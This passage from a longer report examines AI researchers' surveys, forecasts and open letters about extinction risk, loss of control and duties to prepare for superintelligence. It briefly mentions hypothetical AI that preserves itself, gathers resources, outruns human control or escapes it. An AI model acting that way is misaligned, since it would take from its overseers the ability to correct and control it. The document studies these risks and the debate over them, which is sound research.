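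The record helps us choose between views that make different short-run predictions. The tournament's experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would win an Olympiad gold by the time it did, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. Somebody who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI in mathematics should now favour the experts by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. They should also think it somewhat more likely that the experts are right about dates for AGI, because people who expect fast progress in mathematics tend to expect it elsewhere. Their opinion about extinction should barely change, because that risk depends mostly on whether people could control such machines and how governments would respond, and the Olympiad result isn't evidence about either.

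Since 2022 most forecasts of what AI can do have been too slow. This is a better reason to move the panel's date for AGI earlier than to do the same with the dates for HLMI, because HLMI includes physical work and AGI does not. On laundry, the clearest physical test in the 2016 survey, researchers expected success too soon. The experts whose predictions had failed by 2012 had also expected human-level AI too soon, so the direction of the error may change again. Even for AGI, nobody knows how much earlier the date should be.

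Confident claims that something is far away have fared worse. A panelist who says in 2025 that present methods can't produce creative mathematics, and therefore expects little before 2040, has given a reason that can be refuted. When present methods do produce creative mathematics, the panelist may still be right about AGI but needs another reason. Ng's guess that dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away can't be tested this way, and neither can a bare prediction that it will come in five years.

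The poker result may be the most troubling one for the question of researchers' duties, because published researchers in 2022 were wrong about what AI had already done three years earlier. This isn't a sign of incompetence, since a person can be excellent at computer vision and never read about card games. But a plan to start preparing for superintelligence only when it is close depends on somebody noticing that it is close, and specialists who each watch their own part of the field may not notice. Keeping track of what the whole field can do doesn't require predicting the future, and researchers are better placed to do it than almost anyone else.

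## What surveys of AI researchers show

Even if AI researchers' forecasts turn out to be wrong, they are evidence of what the researchers believe. Those beliefs matter to this dispute because people have often dismissed Russell's argument on the grounds that hardly anyone who builds AI shares his concern. Surveys that include questions about this concern can test that claim.

### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016 AAAI surveyed 193 of its fellows, who are accomplished senior researchers, on behalf of Oren Etzioni, the chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. The survey's only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), 80 fellows replied. None of them chose the next 10 years, 6 (7.5%) chose 10 to 25 years, 54 (67.5%) chose more than 25 years and 20 (25%) chose never.

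Etzioni published the result in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a subtitle saying that few of the people who should know believe AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that researchers who placed superintelligence more than 25 years away could not regard it as a threat, because anything that distant is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointing out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had answered the poll and ticked "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the experts who see no danger. They wrote that, by that logic, people should ignore climate change.

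Etzioni's critics were right that a person can expect superintelligence in 2060 and also expect it to be a catastrophe. But they overstated their case when they suggested that he could equally have reported that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable. Three-quarters of the respondents expected it to happen eventually, which is a weaker claim.

Etzioni's poll gave much the same dates as an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, though Etzioni had complained that Bostrom relied on surveys of researchers' opinions. The earlier survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), polled experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Superintelligence would come later than HLMI, so someone who agreed with the median would probably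 have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, which meant after 2041. Bostrom himself thought the respondents had given too little probability to later dates.

Dafoe and Russell report that Bostrom also asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers about harm, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or extremely bad for humanity. This finding contradicts Etzioni's subtitle more directly than any argument about dates does. But "on balance bad" includes outcomes much milder than existential catastrophe, so the finding doesn't show that they saw a 15% chance of one.

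In a response on 2 November 2016, Etzioni said that claims about the risk should be assessed using data, and that his article had offered unique data. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. One of his results does weaken the case for a duty. A quarter of these senior researchers said superintelligence would "never" come, and people who are sure of that have little reason to prepare for it.

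### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The longest series of surveys is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It produced the milestone forecasts that went well in 2016 and badly in 2022. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. They found e-mail addresses for 20,066 of these people, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people. In 2022 they had written to a random half of the people who had published at two of the conferences and received 738 responses.

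AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting only people who worry about AI. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. When a pilot showed that a $50 reward raised the response rate, AI Impacts offered it to everyone. It also gave most questions to a random subset of respondents, to keep the survey short. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the organization's 2024 survey, and its subtitle sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but its own 2023 survey was larger.

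The best-known result comes from a question that every respondent received. Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022. Although 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% of those optimists still gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome.

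The median of 5% for "extremely bad" is not necessarily the opinion of a typical researcher. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives medians for the five outcomes of 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, from best to worst. They add up to only 60%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. This happens when many people give most of their probability to one or two outcomes, and different people favour different outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" was 14%, nearly three times the median, because a minority gave it a very high probability.

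The mean probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell even though the date by which respondents, as a group, saw an even chance of HLMI moved 13 years closer over the same period.

Some of the questions were close to being about superintelligence. The median respondent thought there was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people in every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would be within 30 years. Respondents also considered a version of Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do nearly all research and so make technology advance more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. In 2009, the AAAI panel had reported overall scepticism about an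 intelligence explosion. Its 25 members and the survey respondents were different people answering different questions, but by 2023 one could no longer say that the field as a whole was sceptical.

### How much the wording matters

Grace and colleagues asked about both HLMI, which is defined by tasks, and "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not employers adopted it. Because an occupation is made up of tasks, the two events should come at about the same time. But respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022.

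This looks like a framing effect, in which people answer essentially the same question differently because its wording has changed. The questions also differed in two other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who received the other question had first given dates for automating truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

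Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast makes no sense as a forecast and that readers should mostly use the 2047 answer, because researchers were probably thinking more clearly about that question. He may be right, but he finds 2047 reasonable partly because it is closer to what he expects. One could as easily argue that researchers think more clearly about a specific job, such as surgery, than about an abstract idea.

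The other framing effect is harder to explain away, because both groups were asked about the same event. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the probability of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The rest estimated the probability of HLMI within given numbers of years. The first group's answers imply a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and the second group's imply a 50% chance within 34. Grace and colleagues had assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference in opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

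Grace and colleagues combine the two sets of answers, which gives a date between them. They also have to fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues also had to decide how to record answers of "never", which they entered as 100 million years in 2023.

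These choices affect the argument for starting early. If preparation takes ten years and the HLMI dates are right, starting in 2033 instead of 2023 raises the chance that HLMI arrives before preparation is finished from 22% to 42%. For full automation, AI researchers surveyed in the same month gave a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116. If the chance again rises evenly between the dates, the same delay raises the chance of being too late from about 7% to about 13%.

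The answers about extinction were steadier. Besides the question about five outcomes, respondents received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for the general question, 5% for the one covering only the next hundred years, and 10% for the one in which the cause had to be human inability to control AI. The median for the question about control should not be higher than the general one, because every catastrophe it covers also counts in the general question. But the two sets of answers were similar, with 47% of respondents giving at least 10% for the general question and 51% for the question about control. Because respondents favour round numbers, this small difference was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

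### What researchers think the field should do

Grace and colleagues also named Russell in their survey and summarised his argument that a very capable machine would carry out people's instructions to the letter and miss what they wanted, which was Wiener's worry about the bottle factory. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this at least a very important problem, including 13% who put it among the most important in the field. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

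This is close to Ng's position that some important problems are not yet worth working on, but it doesn't quite amount to rejecting Russell's. If one AI researcher in ten should work on control, the next researcher to choose a project could reasonably answer that control is about as valuable as anything else. The answers do count against the stronger view that control should be an intrinsic part of everyone's work.

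The share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it was getting rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about four times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. The later two-point rise could easily be chance. Nearly all of the increase came before the release of ChatGPT, since the 2022 survey closed on 3 August, almost four months earlier.

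The growth in support is more striking because respondents were comparing the right amount of safety research with the current amount. The current amount grew between 2016 and 2022, so a researcher whose idea of the right amount had stayed the same would have become less likely to ask for more. However, the question was about what society should do. A researcher can want governments to fund more safety research without feeling obliged to do any, so the 70% gives stronger support to the claim that somebody should do this work than to the claim that AI researchers have a special duty to do it.

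Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If researchers have a duty of conditional anticipation, most of those who publish at the leading conferences had made little progress on it by 2023. Yet 55% of respondents thought that other people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. They may have been right about the public, but few of them had examined the question closely enough to know which concerns would remain if people understood the research better.

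Researchers surveyed in 2023 disagreed about the pace of AI progress. Asked what rate over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted a long way since 2023, but the two results can't be compared directly, because the 2023 question covered all AI progress worldwide and did not offer stopping as an answer.

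### What worries them most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team assigned each of the 3,718 replies to up to three of 51 categories. About 126 people (3.4%) named existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

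No single worry was common, and existential risk came up about a third as often as the leading one. Alignment and control, the problem Russell writes about, was a separate category, with 4.0% of replies. Adding the categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment brings the total to at most 12%. Even on this generous count, about nine researchers in ten were most worried about something else.

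In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article about the survey, the team drew a bolder conclusion: "Our survey suggests not". That doesn't follow, because respondents could name only their greatest worry. Suppose that each of a hundred researchers sees a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will fill the next election with fake videos. All hundred may name the videos. The London team would then find no concern about extinction, while Grace's survey would find a median estimate of 5%, and both would be accurate reports of the same opinions.

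The reverse is possible too. If three researchers in a hundred gave extinction a 50% chance and the other 97 gave it no chance, 3% might name it as their main worry, but the median probability would be zero. So we can't infer much about either figure from the other.

Grace's 2023 respondents combined the two attitudes. About half of them rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with incorrectly set goals ranked seventh. The same people had also answered the question about long-run outcomes that produced the 5% median. The two surveys' results on everyday risks are largely similar.

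A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and few people would expect fake videos to kill that many. Researchers who multiplied probability by harm would therefore put extinction first. Perhaps most people don't choose their worries by this calculation, particularly when the danger seems distant and they see nothing they could do about it. Perhaps some of those who write "5%" mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". The surveys don't show which explanation is right.

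The probability, however rough, is the more relevant of the two to the question of duty. Price's argument about low bars requires only that the chance be too large to ignore, whether or not anyone worries about it. The London answers are better evidence of what researchers will choose to work on if nobody asks them to do otherwise.

### Who is responsible

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked whether the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. Two-thirds of respondents agreed. This surprised the team, who think developers of a technology have found it easy in the past to shift responsibility to its users.

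Holding people responsible for harm after the event is different from expecting them to anticipate it. But it is usually unfair to blame people for harm they could not have foreseen, so those who accept the blame have reason to accept some duty to foresee. The respondents may also have been thinking of companies rather than individual researchers like themselves. And the impacts in question could be those of biased hiring software or of superintelligence, and anticipating one is very different from anticipating the other.

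The word "responsible" can mean several things. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides responsibility into obligation (how far someone should take the lead on a risk), capability (whether they have the skills and resources to deal with it) and causal influence (how far they contribute to the harm). A doctoral student who invents a training method may have considerable causal influence but very little capability. The London question doesn't distinguish these, so the two-thirds who agreed with it may have had different kinds of responsibility in mind.

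Nearly a quarter of the worries researchers stated concerned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, all of which are things users do. Smaller numbers worried about the technology itself or the people who make it. O'Donovan and colleagues see the worries about use as some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

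### The dispute over methods

The London team think Grace asked the wrong questions. They object that she treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. They also note that the organisation behind her survey focuses on existential risk. They value researchers' answers as evidence of how those closest to the technology see its risks now, rather than as predictions.

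The first objection is fair against many people who quote the survey, but less so against Grace and colleagues, who warn that their respondents are not skilled forecasters. The complaint about variety is weaker, because the published results show that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the extremely good and the extremely bad outcome, and that hardly any question produced a consensus. An open question does have one clear advantage, since it doesn't suggest extinction to people who weren't thinking about it.

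Grace replied in the AI Impacts FAQ that her methods were better in most respects that matter. Her main point was about non-response bias, which arises when people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. She put the London survey's response rate at 4% and her own at 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6% for the London survey.

Both figures for the London survey are correct, because they count different things. The team invited 99,516 people, chosen at random from those who had papers on a website where researchers post work before publication. Of these, 7,595 (7.6%) started the survey and 5,318 finished it. The team then kept only the 4,260 who had ticked "yes" on a consent form. The table gives the same types of count for both surveys, with percentages based on all invitations for the London survey and on working e-mail addresses for Grace's.

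| | UCL, 2024 | Expert Survey, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (17.7%) |
| Finished | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (14.4%) |
| Counted as respondents | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (15.0%) |

Some of the London invitations must also have gone to addresses that no longer worked. If the share was 8%, as it was for Grace, the last London figure rises only to 4.7%. On any fair comparison, researchers were two to three times as likely to respond to Grace. Grace paid them and sent several reminders, while the London team offered no payment and sent two reminders.

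A higher response rate makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, but they were only about 8.5% of the researchers Grace had reached. Likewise, the people who told the London team that they worried most about something other than existential risk were under 4% of those invited. Both teams can draw conclusions about the whole field only by assuming that the majority who didn't respond think roughly as the respondents do.

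Grace has some evidence for that assumption. About 15% of those who opened her survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who began it finished, so few people can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Women were less likely to respond and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction, which would bias the result downward.

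Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken the survey out of concern about the subject, yet their median answer was also 5%. This is good evidence against the charge that worried researchers inflated the result. It also makes the 5% less informative, because people who have barely thought about a question have little to base a probability on.

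The figure also varies between surveys. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, which asked researchers at two leading conferences about the same five outcomes. About 20% responded, a higher rate than in Grace's 2023 survey, and the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Nobody can say whether the gap is due to the different year, the different respondents or chance. A few per cent is a reasonable summary of the medians.

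Bias can be much worse than it is likely to have been in either team's survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard University event answered a slightly reworded version of Grace's extinction question. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The rewording, and the use of ranges instead of asking for a number, may explain some of the difference from Grace's result, but much of it is probably due to the audience's interest in existential risk, which they had chosen to come and hear about.

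Grace also concedes that her respondents may not have been imagining literal extinction, since the questions covered permanent disempowerment as well, and some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. Journalists who report a 5% chance of extinction may therefore be misstating what many respondents meant.

### Why researchers disagree

Researchers disagree partly about what current methods can do. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a 2025 survey of 475 AAAI members, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Those respondents could still expect new approaches to produce it soon. In O'Donovan and colleagues' own survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were about five times as likely as the others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% versus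 1%), and far less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

The AAAI survey also asked members to choose between pursuing AGI directly and designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 77% chose the second. They evidently think AI researchers should consider what their systems do, but their answer doesn't show that they think anyone should study superintelligence. Many may have chosen it because they doubt AGI is a sensible goal.

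Severin Field asked 111 AI experts more directly about duty in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field divides opinion into two broad camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent people may be unable to control.

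Learning the arguments may make researchers more worried, but researchers who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. A sceptic who has never heard the term may still have come across the idea and found it implausible. But a researcher who doesn't know the central step of Bostrom's argument probably hasn't considered and rejected it, and going by Field's figures, that could describe a large part of the field.

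## Open letters, expert panels and the change in attitudes after 2014

Researchers who sign an open letter or write a panel report publicly support a message they have chosen, whereas survey respondents answer someone else's questions in private. AI researchers have made such public statements repeatedly since 2015. In the first letter they asked one another for more research, but in the most recent ones they ask governments to be ready to restrain them.

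### The 2015 letter and its agenda

In early January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Max Tegmark, held a private conference in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and people worried about existential risk. According to CRASSH, a humanities and social science centre at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) helped to organise it and CSER's Jaan Tallinn paid for it. An open letter followed about a week later. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 early signatories, including Russell, Horvitz, Bostrom, the president of AAAI and all three founders of DeepMind.

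The letter has four paragraphs and doesn't mention superintelligence. The signatories recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and wrote that AI systems must do what people want. This placed a duty on the field as a whole but didn't require any individual signatory to do anything differently.

The research agenda that accompanied the letter, by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark, divided the technical work into four problems. Verification means checking that engineers built the system right, and validity means checking that they built the right system. Wiener's bottle factory would pass the first check, because it does what its owner specified, but fail the second. Security means protecting the system from tampering, and control means being able to fix it after finding out that it is wrong. Much of the agenda concerned ordinary matters such as privacy, jobs and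 self-driving cars. It quoted Horvitz's questions only towards the end, about whether people could lose control of a superintelligence and what research might prevent that.

Tegmark wanted the letter to be broad because he hoped to find common ground between people who thought superintelligence a serious existential risk and people who thought the press was maligning their field. Oren Etzioni, who was in the second group, signed it. Twenty months later he published the article arguing that few experts regard AI as a threat to humanity. This was consistent with signing, because the letter had not committed him to any view about superintelligence. The letter also didn't cover how likely a disaster was, when it might happen, or whether there was anything researchers should refuse to build.

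### The One Hundred Year Study

Horvitz thought the questions of the 2008-2009 AAAI panel were too large for a single study. He proposed a century-long programme, which Stanford accepted in 2014, according to the programme's site, AI100. Every five years a standing committee recruits a new panel of people who build AI or study its effects on society.

The first panel, chaired by Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* in September 2016. Its 17 members included Etzioni and Rodney Brooks. They considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. They saw no imminent threat to humankind, and recommended that governments acquire more expertise in AI and remove obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. The panel therefore wanted researchers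 to study consequences, but mainly those of systems that already existed or soon would.

They wrote little about loss of control beyond the sentence that angered Russell, in which they claimed that superhuman robots were neither on the horizon nor "probably even possible". Russell accused them of tribalism and complained that they had offered no argument or evidence for this claim. He also found it odd to defend AI by promising that it would never succeed.

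The panel did describe senior researchers' views accurately for the period it covered, the next 14 years. Hardly anyone who answered Etzioni's poll that year expected superintelligence so soon. But most respondents expected it eventually, so the panel went well beyond their views when it said that superintelligence was not "probably even possible". It could have described a city in 2030 without addressing that question.

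Russell had no direct evidence of the panel's motives either. The panel wrote that misunderstandings about AI could create opposition to useful technology, which fits his charge of defensiveness. But it made the disputed remark while contrasting real AI with AI in films, so its members may have overstated their case because they were tired of questions about killer robots, rather than out of tribal instinct.

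The study's third panel reported in November 2026. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's 12 conclusions. One is that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and another is that even five years earlier, few people had predicted where AI would be now. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, who chaired the panel, gave a talk on the report at Stanford that month. According to the notice for the talk, Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), he would end with the previous panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling (building AI with ever more data and computing power) would go.

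The new panel expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more, because it thinks that good data for scaling is running short and that computing power costs too much. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, also quotes the panel's warning that "this report will be out of date by the time you read it".

Two panels from the same programme, ten years apart, make a better comparison than two unrelated letters. The contrast shows that a mainstream panel can now discuss risks that its predecessor associated with films. But the panels had different members, so it doesn't show that any of the 2016 panelists changed their minds. Several of the new panel's conclusions concern hacking, weapons and faked images, so it hasn't simply adopted Russell's position.

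### From principles to a prohibition

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held another conference, this time at Asilomar, where the AAAI panel had met. Participants voted on draft principles and kept the 23 that at least 90% of them supported. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers later signed the principles.

The Asilomar principles put a clearer duty on individuals than the 2015 letter did. They describe the designers and builders of advanced AI as "stakeholders in the moral implications" of its use and misuse, with a responsibility to shape those implications. They also require planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact. Another principle seems to answer the Stanford panel by advising against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, since there is no consensus on them. This amounts to a duty to consider what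 highly capable AI could do if it is built, without having to predict when. The principles don't specify who should estimate the expected impact, or what a signatory should do if an employer ignores them.

The institute published its next letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit. It also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. No major laboratory announced a pause in response.

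The signatories did not explain why six months would be enough. It probably wasn't, since Russell's group needed eight years to get from its off-switch result to an assistant for Minecraft players. But the signatories did say who had to act and what they had to stop doing, which nobody had done in 2015 or 2017.

By contrast, the Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety published that May, is a single sentence. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it. More than a hundred professors of AI signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel that doubted that people would lose control of AI on a large scale, also signed.

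The statement doesn't specify how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what should be done about it, and it assigns no duty to researchers. A "global priority" might mean a treaty, a research budget or a ban, and the head of an AI company could sign the statement and then start training a larger model. Still, anyone who signs it must think the risk of extinction is more than negligible, which the 2015 letter did not require.

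In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, along with politicians, clergy and more than 100,000 members of the public. The three company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this statement.

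This was the first of these documents to make a prohibition depend on scientists' collective judgement. The signatories wanted scientists to judge whether a particular way of building superintelligence was safe, and without a consensus the prohibition would remain. Sceptics may object that researchers who can't foresee superintelligence can't certify that it is safe, but the signatories didn't ask them to forecast when it will arrive. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI, the signatories put it on people who want to build superintelligence. They didn't explain who would measure the consensus or how an inspector would recognise a project to build superintelligence before it succeeded.

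By then the argument had also spread well beyond computer science. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. Its backers include teachers' and actors' unions and an association of Christian leaders.

### The employees' letter of 2026

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) work for the AI companies themselves. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported 1,134 names on the first day, and *Pacing the Frontier* now lists 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic. The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. This is essentially Good's intelligence explosion, with less certainty about its speed.

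They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. News reports overstated this request. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down. As Stan points out, they wanted the option to slow down later and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

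The signatories turned to government because, they argued, every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The argument is sound within limits, but also convenient, because it moves the duty from the person who writes the code to an international body that doesn't exist. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved. The signatories did not specify what would trigger a slowdown or who would decide.

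Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports two objections to the campaign. Mark Zuckerberg said that preaching doom and centralising control was the greater danger, although Meta's chief scientist had signed. Others suspected the leading companies of trying to change the rules in their own favour. By September, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, the Chinese side was calling the campaign a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown that only the leading companies control could preserve their lead. That is a good reason to examine who would control it, but it doesn't show that the signatories are wrong about the danger.

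### What a signature shows

Schulman also said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. If a hundred engineers each worry privately and each believes the others don't, all of them may keep quiet. Once all hundred have signed, each knows that the others are worried and that the others know it too. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason in 2023, writing that people still found it hard to speak up about extreme risks. A signature is good evidence that someone is willing to take a public position, and a long list of signatures makes it easier for others to speak.

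A list of signatures is poor evidence of what the typical researcher thinks, because it doesn't show how many people saw the letter and decided not to sign. Some people who didn't sign disagreed, but others disliked a phrase, feared for their jobs or never opened the e-mail. A list of 1,171 employees would look the same whether 5% or 80% of their colleagues agreed with the letter.

The signature counts also include people who weren't experts. The 2015 letter had nearly 7,000 signatures by the time AI Magazine printed it with an article by Russell and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute later counted over 8,000. By then anybody could sign, and signatories described their own occupations. The Future of Life Institute (2016) said it checked e-mail addresses, filtered out spam and duplicates and had a person review each name. It marked a signature as verified only if it had been in direct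 contact with the signatory or had found a public declaration. These checks can catch impostors, but they don't establish whether a signatory has expertise in AI.

A signature also doesn't show why someone signed. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signatories of the pause letter for their reasons. Few had expected a six-month pause to happen. Many were worried about competition between companies or the speed of change, and fewer about human extinction, although newspapers had treated the letter as a warning of doom.

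These limits matter less when a letter is evidence against a universal claim. One signature from Hinton or Bengio is enough to disprove the statement that no serious researcher worries about extinction, but showing that most researchers worry about it requires a survey.

### Near-term and long-term concerns

The common ground that Tegmark had looked for in 2015 was hard to keep. Researchers who studied biased software, surveillance and working conditions increasingly saw talk of superintelligence as competing with their own work. People began to treat "near-term" and "long-term" concerns, or AI ethics and AI safety, as opposing sides.

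The pause letter made the quarrel public. Its first footnote cited a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which described the dangers of large language models and likened them to "stochastic parrots". Within days, Bender, Gebru and two co-authors replied that the letter misdirected attention. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but wrote that the harms of AI are already here and come from the acts of people and corporations, not from imaginary powerful minds. Gebru also said of the Statement on AI Risk that some of the people warning about AI had put billions of dollars into the companies building it.

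They argue that a legislator who spends the year on extinction has less time for hiring software that rejects qualified applicants. They also argue that people who picture a machine escaping control may forget to blame the company that chose to build and sell it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied to the first argument that societies can manage several risks at once. Both sides are making claims about how attention works, and researchers can test those claims.

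In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the scarcity argument, that concern about extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about extinction but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. The scarcity argument therefore looks weak for public opinion. It could still be right about research budgets or parliamentary time, where giving more to one problem leaves less for others.

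The second part of the argument doesn't apply to everyone concerned about superintelligence. Russell blames the way companies choose to build AI, and the pause letter demanded that particular kinds of organisation stop doing something. This part of the argument applies better to the one-sentence statement, which company heads could sign without accepting any responsibility.

The labels are also misleading. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate several separate questions, including how advanced the technology is, how soon its effects will come, and how certain and extreme they are. For example, a system that exists today might help to entrench a dictatorship for a century. That would be a long-term effect of a near-term technology, so it is not clearly the concern of either camp.

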